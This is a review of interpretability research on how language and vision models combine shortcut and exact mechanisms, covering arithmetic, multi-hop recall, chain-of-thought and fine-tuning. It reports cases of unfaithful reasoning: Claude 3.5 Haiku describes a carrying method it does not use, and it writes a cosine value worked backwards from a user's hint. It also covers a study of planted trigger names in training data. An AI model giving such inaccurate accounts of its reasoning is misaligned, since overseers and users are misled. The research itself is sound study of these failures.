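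They then replaced parts of the network with versions saved at other points in training. Putting the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network hardly changed their behaviour, except in those from the very start, so this layer had stayed almost the same while the strategy changed. Freezing the first layer at any point kept the strategy from changing. The change came from first-layer heads, which at first attended from each label to the image before it and later to the label itself.

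The shared second layer also helped copying emerge. When Singh and colleagues made the labels random in every sequence, so that only copying could work, a new network learned very slowly. It learned quickly when given the second layer from the finished recall network. A second layer from a network trained only on recall also helped, but only if taken from an intermediate stage of training. Once recall had formed fully, copying did not emerge even on data that allowed both.

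The network's behaviour switches from one strategy to the other, but the circuits behind them overlap. Removing the second layer would disable whichever strategy the network was using at the time, so the layer is shared, much like BERT's word-matching heads. Neither strategy is a shortcut in the usual sense, since both give the right answer on every training sequence.

The data again determined which strategy lasted. When the matching image in the sequence was identical to the one the model had to label, copying became easier and persisted, and in a 12-layer transformer it showed no sign of fading by the end of the run. Longer training might still change which strategy a model uses, since in some two-layer models with feed-forward blocks, copying faded and later returned.

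## Do large language models run a heuristic and an exact route on the same question?

A small transformer trained only on modular addition can end up relying on a single mechanism, but large language models, which learn arithmetic and geography as by-products of predicting text, often reach an answer by several routes at once. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced such routes in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found parallel mechanisms on almost every prompt examined. Some of the heuristic routes supply part of a correct computation. Others are shortcuts, which rely on an association and give the right answer only as long as it holds.

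### Tracing one prompt at a time

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the tracing method, which produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how the parts of a network contributed to one particular output. Single neurons make poor parts for such a diagram because they often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the network's feed-forward layers. The substitute has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average word. Many of the features respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

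For each prompt, the researchers add correction terms so that the substitute network reproduces the original activations exactly, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, which the graph shows as arrows. Because the substitute could produce the same output in a different way from the original network, they also test the graph in the original. They inhibit a group of features, usually by setting its activity to a negative multiple of the normal value, and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

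Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The examples are good evidence that parallel routes exist in this model, but they don't show how common those routes are. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they can't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another.

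### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "36+59=" with 95. In the graph for this prompt, one path estimates the size of the sum and another computes its last digit. On the size path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The paths meet in late features that favour 95.

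Neither path could produce the answer alone. Suppose the size path gives each candidate a score of 10 minus its distance from 92, and the last-digit path adds 6 to every number ending in 5:

| Candidate | Size path | Last-digit path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 92 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 95 | 7 | 6 | 13 |

These scores are invented, but they show why the estimate doesn't have to be precise. The nearest wrong answers with the right last digit are 10 away, so the right answer has the highest total whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

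Interventions in the original network support the separation between the size path and the last-digit path. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the last-digit features of either number, the rest of the last-digit path weakened, while the size path stayed mostly intact. Inhibiting the size features had the opposite effect. Without the feature for the ending 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Removing the feature for the ending 9 gave 91, which doesn't quite fit this pattern because 6 + 6 ends in 2. In BERT, by contrast, removing heads that served the shortcut also disabled the better mechanism.

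The last-digit path relies on a memorised table of digit pairs, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why some intermediate step of this kind is necessary. A feature responds when a weighted sum of its inputs is positive. Suppose one feature had to respond to every pair of numbers that adds up to 5. Its weighted sum would have to be positive for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four numbers, so their two weighted sums add up to the same total, and at least one of them must be positive. The feature would therefore also respond to a pair that adds up to 4 or 6.

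The table works outside arithmetic exercises. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active when the model had to supply the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the right answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. A mechanism that had only memorised common sums would not transfer in this way.

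When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The graph for that exchange contained the same features as before and nothing like the school method.

### Is there an exact route at all?

When Claude adds two numbers, the last-digit path computes that digit exactly, but no single path computes the whole answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models generally do arithmetic this way, with a "bag of heuristics" and no algorithm. They studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in which each number is a single unit of text.

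They first looked for the important components by replacing one component's output at a time with its output on a different sum. They then set the output of each component outside the selected circuit to its average over all arithmetic prompts. The circuit alone kept 96% of the full network's performance, measured by the correct answer's score relative to the highest score. In the middle and late layers, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough.

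Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is highly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues listed such rules and matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one of them. Their evidence that a few neurons are sufficient comes from ablation, but they matched neurons to rules using activations. A neuron counted as a match if the prompts that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule predicts, so a matched neuron can still depart from its rule on many prompts. The circuit search used only problems that the model answered correctly.

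Ameisen and colleagues broadly agree with this account. They found almost no features that represent the complete answer before the very last layers. The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as exact, because a set of partial rules can be exact together. For example, the rules "between 150 and 180" and "ends in 8" are both strictly true of 158 and leave only 158, 168 and 178, so one more rule can settle the answer. Ameisen and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that models represent a number by its size and by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Those results are consistent with an algorithm that handles each remainder separately and combines them at the end, similar to the rotations in small networks trained on modular addition.

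However, this mechanism develops differently from the one in grokking. Nikankin and colleagues found that heuristics appeared throughout training and explained most of the model's arithmetic even early on, so they saw no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph for this prompt contains both a two-step route and a direct one. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote Austin. In the direct route, the Dallas features have positive connections to the Austin features, which could reflect a learned association between the two cities.

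Interventions confirm the two-step path. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to output other state capitals. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features, the model's answer became Sacramento.

The evidence for the direct association is weaker because it comes from the graph. Inhibiting the Dallas features cannot isolate this association, because both routes start with those features. In the California experiment, the direct association should still have favoured Austin, but the new state signal overrode it. However, the researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features, so the result does not show how much the direct association contributes to the ordinary answer.

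Unlike the size path in addition, the direct association between Dallas and Austin depends on a fact about the world that the prompt may override. If a prompt described a fictional map with Dallas in California, the two-step path could adapt, but the association would still favour Austin. The approximate size of 36 + 59 follows from the two numbers, so no change in the data can make it point to an answer far from the true sum. In the summed margin, the size path therefore adds to the correct answer's score on every sum, while the association becomes a negative term on the questions where it fails.

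In *MicroLens* (2026), Zahedi, Zhu and Wu repeated the Dallas test on more cities with Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. They read the model's activations with a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a vector inside the network tends to make more likely after the remaining layers have processed it. They then edited these vectors, typically by removing the part that stands for Texas and adding four times as much of the part that stands for California. They counted an edit as a success if the model named the new state's capital.

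| Edit | US cities | Cities worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country at the city's name | 92% | 98% |
| Swap the city itself at its name | 65% | 85% |
| Swap the state or country at the last word of the prompt | At most 8% | At most 22% |

Random edits never succeeded. The model therefore uses the state or country to find the capital, and does so at the position of the city's name. The lens also decoded "Texas" at the last word from layer 23 onwards, but swapping it there rarely produced the new capital. On the Dallas question, that swap made the model answer "California".

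Reading activations would also have been misleading for the worldwide cities. At the last word, the capital became readable at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases, as one would expect from a memorised link between city and capital. Yet swapping the country at the city's name changed the answer almost every time. A direct link could still exist alongside the two-step route, but it was too weak to preserve the original answer against an edit of this size. These tests cover only questions the model answered correctly, 25 of 46 for US cities and 30 of 51 worldwide. In most of its errors, the model gave only the result of the first step, such as "Florida" for Tampa, so direct associations did not supply the right answer when the second step failed.

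A successful edit can also mislead, especially if researchers test it on the same cases they fitted it to. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave three models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat" and searched for a direction in the activations that would swap the two outputs. The direction they found worked almost perfectly on dog and cat but had practically no effect on a new pair of words. It was specific to those words rather than part of a general mechanism for choosing an output. The *MicroLens* edits are less exposed to this problem because the directions came from a lens fitted to ordinary web text and the same procedure worked across many cities.

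### Finding an item in a list

Models also use parallel routes when the prompt contains everything they need. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models answer questions about lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". Earlier research had concluded that a model finds the position of the relevant pair and retrieves the answer from there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found a lexical route, which looks for the item paired with the name in the question, and a reflexive route, which uses a direct pointer to the answer word.

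In ordinary use the three routes agree, so the researchers needed a pair of prompts that would separate them. The original prompt is the list above with the question "What does Tim love?" The second prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with the question "What does Ann love?" They copied the activation at the last word of the second prompt into the run on the original one, just before the layers that retrieve the answer. The output depends on what the copied activation contains:

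| Content of the copied activation | Answer from the original list |
|---|---|
| The second position | Jam |
| The name Ann | Ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |

"Pie" was also the correct answer to the second prompt, so the activation might have contained a finished answer, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues ruled this out in a separate experiment.

The main test on Gemma 2 2B used longer lists of 20 groups, each with three linked items. The positional route controlled the answer when the copied position was at the beginning or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers when it was in the middle. Many of the other answers followed the lexical or reflexive route, and those that matched none of the three mostly came from groups close to the copied position. The average logits had sharp peaks at the groups favoured by the lexical and reflexive routes and a broad hump around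 the copied position. The routes' contributions partly added up and partly suppressed one another. A model combining all three routes reproduced the network's next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion weights, although they ran all ten kinds of task on only two of the models. All of the evidence comes from interventions. Like the size estimate in addition problems, the positional route is roughly right, and other routes correct its imprecision. Earlier tests on lists of two or three groups found only one mechanism because position alone is reliable in lists that short.

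### Answers that precede the reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Dutta and colleagues (2024), as cited in Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), found that models solve problems through shortcuts while also following the written steps, and that the two pathways converge in later layers.

Zahedi and colleagues looked for a similar overlap in Gemma 3 4B. They gave it 400 questions with an instruction to think step by step, and kept the 258 it answered correctly. For each question, they checked whether a lens ranked the final answer first anywhere in the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. As a control, they did the same for a plausible wrong answer.

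| Type of question | Correct answers | Answer readable, simpler lens | Answer readable, Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling one fact | 80 | 89% | 92% |
| Combining two facts | 44 | 39% | 43% |
| Deduction and tracking changes | 73 | 53% | 63% |
| Putting objects in order | 61 | 7% | 5% |

The wrong answer was readable in at most 5% of cases for the first three types. For the ordering puzzles it was readable in 16% to 20%, more often than the right one, so the model apparently solved those while writing the steps. Zahedi and colleagues only read activations and did not edit the early answer, so it may have no influence on the final one, like "Texas" at the last word of the Dallas question.

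Jia and Mu intervened on the written text instead. They took problems that Gemma 2 9B had solved correctly in at least three steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. If the model depended on the changed step, its final answer should be wrong. It was wrong in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (school mathematics), 22.3% on MMLU (broad knowledge) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult tasks). The model's ordinary accuracy on these sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it followed the altered step more often on harder tasks.

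Jia and Mu attribute almost all of the explained variation to difficulty, but the type of error also mattered. On multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, altered numbers led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases, while altered statements did so in at most about 24%. Ignoring an error is weak evidence for a parallel internal route, because the original question remained in the prompt and the model could have recalculated the result in the steps it wrote afterwards.

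Lindsey and colleagues found a clearer case of a shortcut behind written reasoning. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and added that a person had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model cannot calculate this cosine directly. The graph showed that it instead worked backwards from the hint, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it wrote as the cosine. Inhibiting the features for the hint moved the response away from 0.8, and changing the hint changed the result to match. On a comparable problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model did calculate the root, and a wrong hint did not change the answer.

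### When the association wins

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use competing routes to explain why models give wrong answers to questions whose relevant facts they know. One of their examples asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking, although washing the car requires bringing it. In their model, a prompt activates a constraint-sensitive path, which takes account of the car, and a shortcut path, which responds to the distance. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities is then roughly at least

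(*π*ₛ / *π*꜀) × (*q*ₛ / *q*꜀)

Here *π*ₛ and *π*꜀ are the frequencies in the pretraining data of the patterns behind the shortcut path and the constraint-sensitive path, and *q*ₛ and *q*꜀ are the probabilities that each path gives to its own answer. If the shortcut pattern is four times as common and both paths give their own answers a probability of 90%, the wrong answer has a probability of 72% and the right one 18%.

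Hu and colleagues average the paths' probabilities, whereas image classifiers sum the routes' logits. In the average, a path with a weight of 20% can contribute at most 20 percentage points to its answer's probability, however high its confidence. With summed logits, a core margin of 5 against a shortcut margin of 3 gives the right answer a probability of 88%, and a strong enough core signal can always outweigh the shortcut. If the averaging model is correct, increasing a network's confidence in the constraint would not help unless the paths' weights also changed.

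The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two paths. Hu and colleagues think this holds when the two cues rarely appeared together in pretraining. If the model has often seen them together, it can learn which cue matters in which context and avoid the error.

They tested the idea on eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models without internet access. In 2,925 questions, the models had to choose between two similar scientists from a description with one decisive fact, such as that the person did not formulate special relativity. When the only options were the two names, the models' error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. On 500 everyday questions similar to the car wash question, the error rates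 were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

All of this evidence is behavioural. Hu and colleagues did not examine activations or intervene on them, so the two paths describe the errors but have not yet been identified as mechanisms. A correct answer to a separate factual question shows that the model has the fact, but the constraint-sensitive path may not have run on the question it got wrong. Inhibiting the shortcut association inside the network could test whether that path ran. If it was active but outweighed, the right answer should emerge.

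## Does fine-tuning place a shortcut beside a language model's existing skill or in its place?

Fine-tuning continues a language model's training on a smaller data set, usually for one task. The model often already has some skill at that task, which researchers can measure beforehand. If fine-tuning adds a shortcut, they can check whether the old skill still contributes to the answers. In experiments that allow this check, the skill mostly survives, though the shortcut can outweigh it when the data change.

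### Video questions without the video

Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models that answer questions about video clips, mainly Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. They took the training clips from Something-Something v2, a collection of short videos of simple actions. Each question offers three or four descriptions of a clip, most of which differ only in what happens over time, such as whether a cup moves left or right. Choosing the right answer should therefore require watching the clip.

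A model can also learn patterns in the wording of the answer options that let it answer without the video. To filter out questions the base model could already answer this way, Shin and colleagues asked it each question three times without the video, shuffling the options, and discarded those it got right every time. This removed about a tenth of the questions. They fine-tuned the model on the remaining 57,000 or so and compared its accuracy on the full input with its accuracy on the text alone. As a check, they also left the video in the input but blocked the text's attention to it.

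They tested the model on new clips from the same collection and on Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and freely written questions:

| Test set | Model | With the video | Text only | Attention to video blocked | Gap between video and text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something | Base | 49.1% | 19.3% | 19.5% | 29.8 points |
| Something-Something | Fine-tuned | 89.6% | 49.8% | 49.5% | 39.8 points |
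| Perception Test | Base | 61.1% | 21.3% | 21.5% | 39.8 points |
| Perception Test | Fine-tuned | 61.1% | 38.3% | 38.4% | 22.8 points |

On Something-Something, text-only accuracy rose by 30.5 points, but accuracy with the video rose by more. Because the video now added more to accuracy than before, Shin and colleagues conclude that the shortcut coexists with the model's reading of the video. On Perception Test, text-only accuracy rose by 17.0 points while accuracy with the video did not change. They interpret this narrower gap as displacement, in which the shortcut has replaced part of what the model previously got from the video.

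### Does a narrower gap mean displacement?

The gap between a model's accuracy with and without the video can narrow even if the model uses the video as well as before. Suppose a model answers 61 of 100 questions correctly from the video, and fine-tuning adds a text route that is right on 38. If those 38 are all among the 61, total accuracy stays at 61% and the gap shrinks, but the model can still answer all 61 from the video and now has a second way to answer 38 of them. Distinguishing this redundancy from displacement of the video route would take questions whose wording points to the wrong option, like the minority examples in Waterbirds.

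The filter also exaggerates the rise in text-only accuracy. It removed questions that the base model guessed correctly, which pushed the base model's score on the rest below chance. Perception Test offers three options, so a fine-tuned model whose guesses were unrelated to the base model's would score about 33.3%, which accounts for 12 of the 17 points gained. Only the remaining 5 points clearly exceed guessing. On Something-Something, where guessing scores 25.7%, the fine-tuned model's 49.8% is much stronger evidence that it learned something from the text.

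The model's confidence is evidence that it learned to answer from the text on Perception Test as well. Shin and colleagues measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the options, where 100% means that all options are equally likely. Without the video, this figure was about 82% for the base model and 33% for the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning had therefore taught the model to settle on an answer from the text, though that answer was wrong more often than right. The fine-tuned model still reached 61.1% accuracy with the video, so seeing the video must often have changed its answer.

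The gap narrowed by 2 to 9 points on four of five other benchmarks and widened by about 1 point on the fifth. Total accuracy rose on four of the five, so fine-tuning usually helped even where the gap narrowed.

### Fine-tuning around the shortcut

If the shortcut displaces useful reading of the video, preventing the shortcut should raise accuracy under a shift. Shin and colleagues tested this with a method called VETO, which restricts how fine-tuning can change the weights. They first run the base model on 400 questions without the video and record the inputs to each weight matrix. They then find the directions that account for 95% of the energy in these inputs (their summed squares). On average, this takes about 250 of 3,584 directions. After every training step, they remove the part of the weight change that responds to those directions:

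Δ*W* ← Δ*W* (*I* − *UU*ᵀ)

Here Δ*W* is the accumulated change to a weight matrix, *I* is the identity matrix, and the columns of *U* are the recorded directions. An input that lies entirely in the span of these directions gets the same response as in the base model. The video pushes part of the activations outside that span, and fine-tuning can still use that part.

The results on Something-Something show how much the timing and the choice of directions matter:

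| Fine-tuning method | With the video | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6% | 49.8% |
| Equally many random directions removed at every step | 89.6% | 49.6% |
| Text directions removed once, before training | 88.7% | 49.2% |
| Text directions removed once, after training | 82.4% | 21.6% |
| Text directions removed at every step (VETO) | 89.2% | 25.3% |

With VETO, text-only accuracy ended at chance while accuracy with the video barely changed, so the model's gain on the training distribution did not depend on the shortcut. Removing the same directions after ordinary training lowered accuracy by 7 points. Ordinary fine-tuning must therefore have stored some useful learning in the directions that carried the shortcut, although the model could learn the task without them.

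On Perception Test, VETO reached 64.3%, compared with 61.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 62.1% with random directions removed. The shortcut therefore seems to lower the model's score there by 2 to 3 points, much less than one might expect from the 17-point change in the gap. VETO also beat ordinary fine-tuning on the other five benchmarks, by 1.5 to 3.4 points. These differences may understate the loss, because VETO also blocks legitimate new uses of the text.

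All of these tests used multiple-choice questions, where text-only accuracy is easy to measure. There is no direct measure of the shortcut for free-form answers yet. The rise in text-only accuracy seems to be general, since it was at least 20 points in all seven video models that Shin and colleagues fine-tuned. In the main model, the shortcut appeared within the first pass through the data.

### Dropping the small parts of the update

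VETO has to act during training. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, edit the weight change afterwards, without any further training. They subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned ones and apply a singular value decomposition, which splits the difference into simple components:

Δ*W* = *W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(base) = Σᵢ *σ*ᵢ *u*ᵢ *v*ᵢᵀ

Each component responds to one input direction *v*ᵢ and adds to one output direction *u*ᵢ, with strength *σ*ᵢ. The components run from strongest to weakest. Sun and Troitskii keep the first *k* and add them back to the base weights:

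*W*(edited) = *W*(base) + Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ *σ*ᵢ *u*ᵢ *v*ᵢᵀ

They tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights and on a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion, using four data sets with natural shortcuts. In MultiNLI, the Quora question pairs and the fact-checking set FEVER, the shortcut is shared wording. In CivilComments, it is the mention of certain identity groups, which tends to occur with a toxic label. They measured shortcut reliance as majority-group accuracy minus minority-group accuracy on test sets with balanced groups.

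For each model and data set, they looked for the edit that shrank the group difference most while losing less than 2 points of accuracy. The reductions ranged from 23% for Gemma on MultiNLI to 68% for the small Qwen on CivilComments, and 11 of the 12 exceeded 30%. The paper also claims up to a fivefold reduction on CivilComments, but 68% is closer to threefold. Making the edit requires no group labels, but choosing *k* by the size of the group difference does.

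If accuracy on a balanced test set stays constant while the gap between groups shrinks, the majority group loses about as much accuracy as the minority group gains. Suppose the fine-tuned model gets 90% of majority examples and 72% of minority examples right, for an average of 81% and a gap of 18 points. Cutting the gap by 68% at the same average would give about 84% and 78%. We would expect this pattern if the model's output were a sum of separate shortcut and core terms and the shortcut term shrank.

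The discarded "tail" makes up most of the update. The best edits kept only 5% to 20% of the components, and the singular values fall off so slowly that it takes about three quarters of the components to capture 90% of the update's energy. Dropping so much also moves the model far back towards its base version, which may have had less of the shortcut. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that the gains on any one data set may come from this reversion, from selective removal of the shortcut, or from both.

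The CivilComments experiments included three controls. Keeping the weakest components of the update instead of the strongest made accuracy collapse faster than the group difference. Keeping a random selection gave results in between. The third control used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that restricts the update to a small number of components from the start. LoRA models relied on the shortcut about as much as the fully fine-tuned model, unless they were also less accurate. So a low-rank update does not remove the shortcut by itself, and it matters which components are kept. None of these controls shrinks the entire update evenly, which would show how much of the benefit comes from moving back towards the base model.

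The method should fail to separate the two cues when fine-tuning has taught the model only the shortcut. To create this case, Sun and Troitskii put a fixed marker at the start of every negative film review in a training set and left the positive ones unmarked. The base model already classified about 88% of the test reviews correctly. After fine-tuning, accuracy fell to 51% on a test set where half of each class carried the marker, and the group difference was 83 points.

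Dropping more components raised accuracy and narrowed the group difference. With 5% of the components left, accuracy was 87% and the difference was about 4 points. Fine-tuning had taught the model little that was useful, so the edit mostly undid the fine-tuning. Because the edit puts the base weights back, the recovery does not show whether the fine-tuned model was still computing sentiment.

### Actor names in film reviews

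Disabling a few components inside the fine-tuned model is a more direct test of whether the original skill still operates. Eshuijs and colleagues did this in GPT-2, after tracing its use of planted actors' names mainly to a few late heads. Disabling the heads that pushed strongly towards one label changed the accuracy as follows:

| Review | Actor's name | All heads active | Heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
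| Positive | Linked to positive | 97.7% | 89.4% |
| Positive | Original | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | Linked to negative | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative | Linked to negative | 88.7% | 74.8% |
| Negative | Original | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative | Linked to positive | 31.6% | 61.8% |

The heads helped when the name agreed with the review, hurt when it conflicted, and made almost no difference on reviews with the original name. Without them, the average loss from a conflicting name fell from 30 points to 6. This is strong evidence for a parallel sum, since the model still read sentiment as well as before. The remaining 6-point loss could come from other components, or later heads could have compensated for the missing ones.

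The sentiment skill also survived when the shortcut was much stronger. When Eshuijs and colleagues planted the names in 1% of the training reviews, the models correctly classified only 1% to 7% of negative reviews containing the "positive" actor. On reviews with their original names, average accuracy was about 77%, the same as when 0.01% of the training reviews had planted names. A test without the planted names would therefore not have distinguished a model that almost always follows the shortcut from one that hardly uses it.

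Even when the names appeared in 0.1% of reviews and matched the usual label only 80% of the time, a conflicting name lowered accuracy by 4 points. The model processed frequent names through a few active components and rare names through more. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that the model dedicates components to a shortcut once it sees enough examples of it.

Sun and Troitskii found less consistent locations for the shortcut. On CivilComments, truncating the update in only the feed-forward layers or only the second half of the smallest Qwen model gave much of the benefit of truncating it throughout the model. In the 7-billion-weight model, no single part did. A shortcut tied to one name may be easier to locate than one that depends on many words for identity groups.

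### Gender and profession

When the shortcut has no single location, researchers can try to remove it feature by feature. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) does this for a classifier that predicts professions from short biographies. In the training data, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so gender predicts profession perfectly and training doesn't penalise the classifier for using it.

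The method, SHIFT, finds the sparse-autoencoder features that influence the classifier's answer. A person then looks at the text that activates each feature and removes those that seem irrelevant to the task. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women, so the researchers removed it. Another responded to words such as "nurse" and "RN", which they judged relevant to profession. Because a person makes this judgement, SHIFT doesn't need the minority examples that other methods do. However, a removed feature may also serve the core task, as BERT's word-matching heads did.

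The test uses equal numbers of men and women in each profession. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that after SHIFT the classifier's answers matched the profession 88.5% of the time and the gender 54.0% of the time, where 50% would mean that gender had no influence. The classifier could therefore still identify professions after losing most of its access to gender, even though either cue would have been enough in training. Using autoencoders specialised for rare concepts raised profession accuracy by another 1.7%. These captured features that the general autoencoder had missed, so part of a shortcut can remain in activity that an autoencoder does not capture.

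*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the search for influential features with a sparse linear model. Across three language models, the method's profession accuracy was about the same as SHIFT's, and gender predictions stayed near 50%. It used fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT, particularly for large models.

### Rewards that revive memorised answers

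Fine-tuning can also strengthen a shortcut that a model acquired in pretraining. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes solutions to problems and receives a reward when an automatic check accepts the final answer. Earlier work found that the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math improved on standard tests even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. One explanation is that the model had seen the test questions during pretraining and that reinforcement learning made it more likely to recall their answers.

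Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for this recall in the 7-billion-weight version. They copied activations from the rewarded model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the improvement returned. Copying feed-forward outputs restored much of it up to layer 20, but the effect dropped sharply at layer 21. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, copying restored very little at any layer.

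The LLaMA comparison is weaker than it looks, because LLaMA's accuracy had hardly improved under the false rewards, so patching had little improvement to restore. Qwen3-8B improved substantially and showed signs of having seen the test questions, but its patching results resembled LLaMA's. Yan and colleagues attribute this to weaker memorisation in Qwen3-8B. Either patching can miss the mechanism, or Qwen3-8B's improvement came from something else.

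They then restored the base model's feed-forward weights in a few layers of the rewarded model. The test used questions that they classed as leaked because the model got them wrong before the training and right afterwards:

| Leaked questions from | Base model | Rewarded model | Layers 18–20 restored | Layers 21–22 restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78% | 98% | 86% | 92% |
| MinervaMath | 50% | 88% | 72% | 78% |

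Accuracy hardly changed on questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. This favours a shortcut that sits beside the model's ordinary problem-solving. But the base model scored 78% on questions selected because it had got them wrong, so the selection must have depended partly on chance. Many of the "leaked" questions may be ones that it could already solve some of the time without a memorised answer. On LiveMathBench, a newer set treated as free of leaks, the pattern reversed, and the questions that the model had answered correctly both times were more sensitive to the changes.

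In a more selective test, Yan and colleagues trained a probe to recognise leaked questions from activations in layer 19. Whenever its score was high, they halved the activity of 50 neurons in that layer. On 128 MATH-500 questions the model had learned to answer correctly, the probe triggered the change 79 times and 19 answers became wrong. It never triggered on 100 questions from LiveMathBench. So about 15% of the newly correct MATH-500 answers depended on these neurons. The others may rely on memorised answers stored elsewhere or on ordinary problem-solving.
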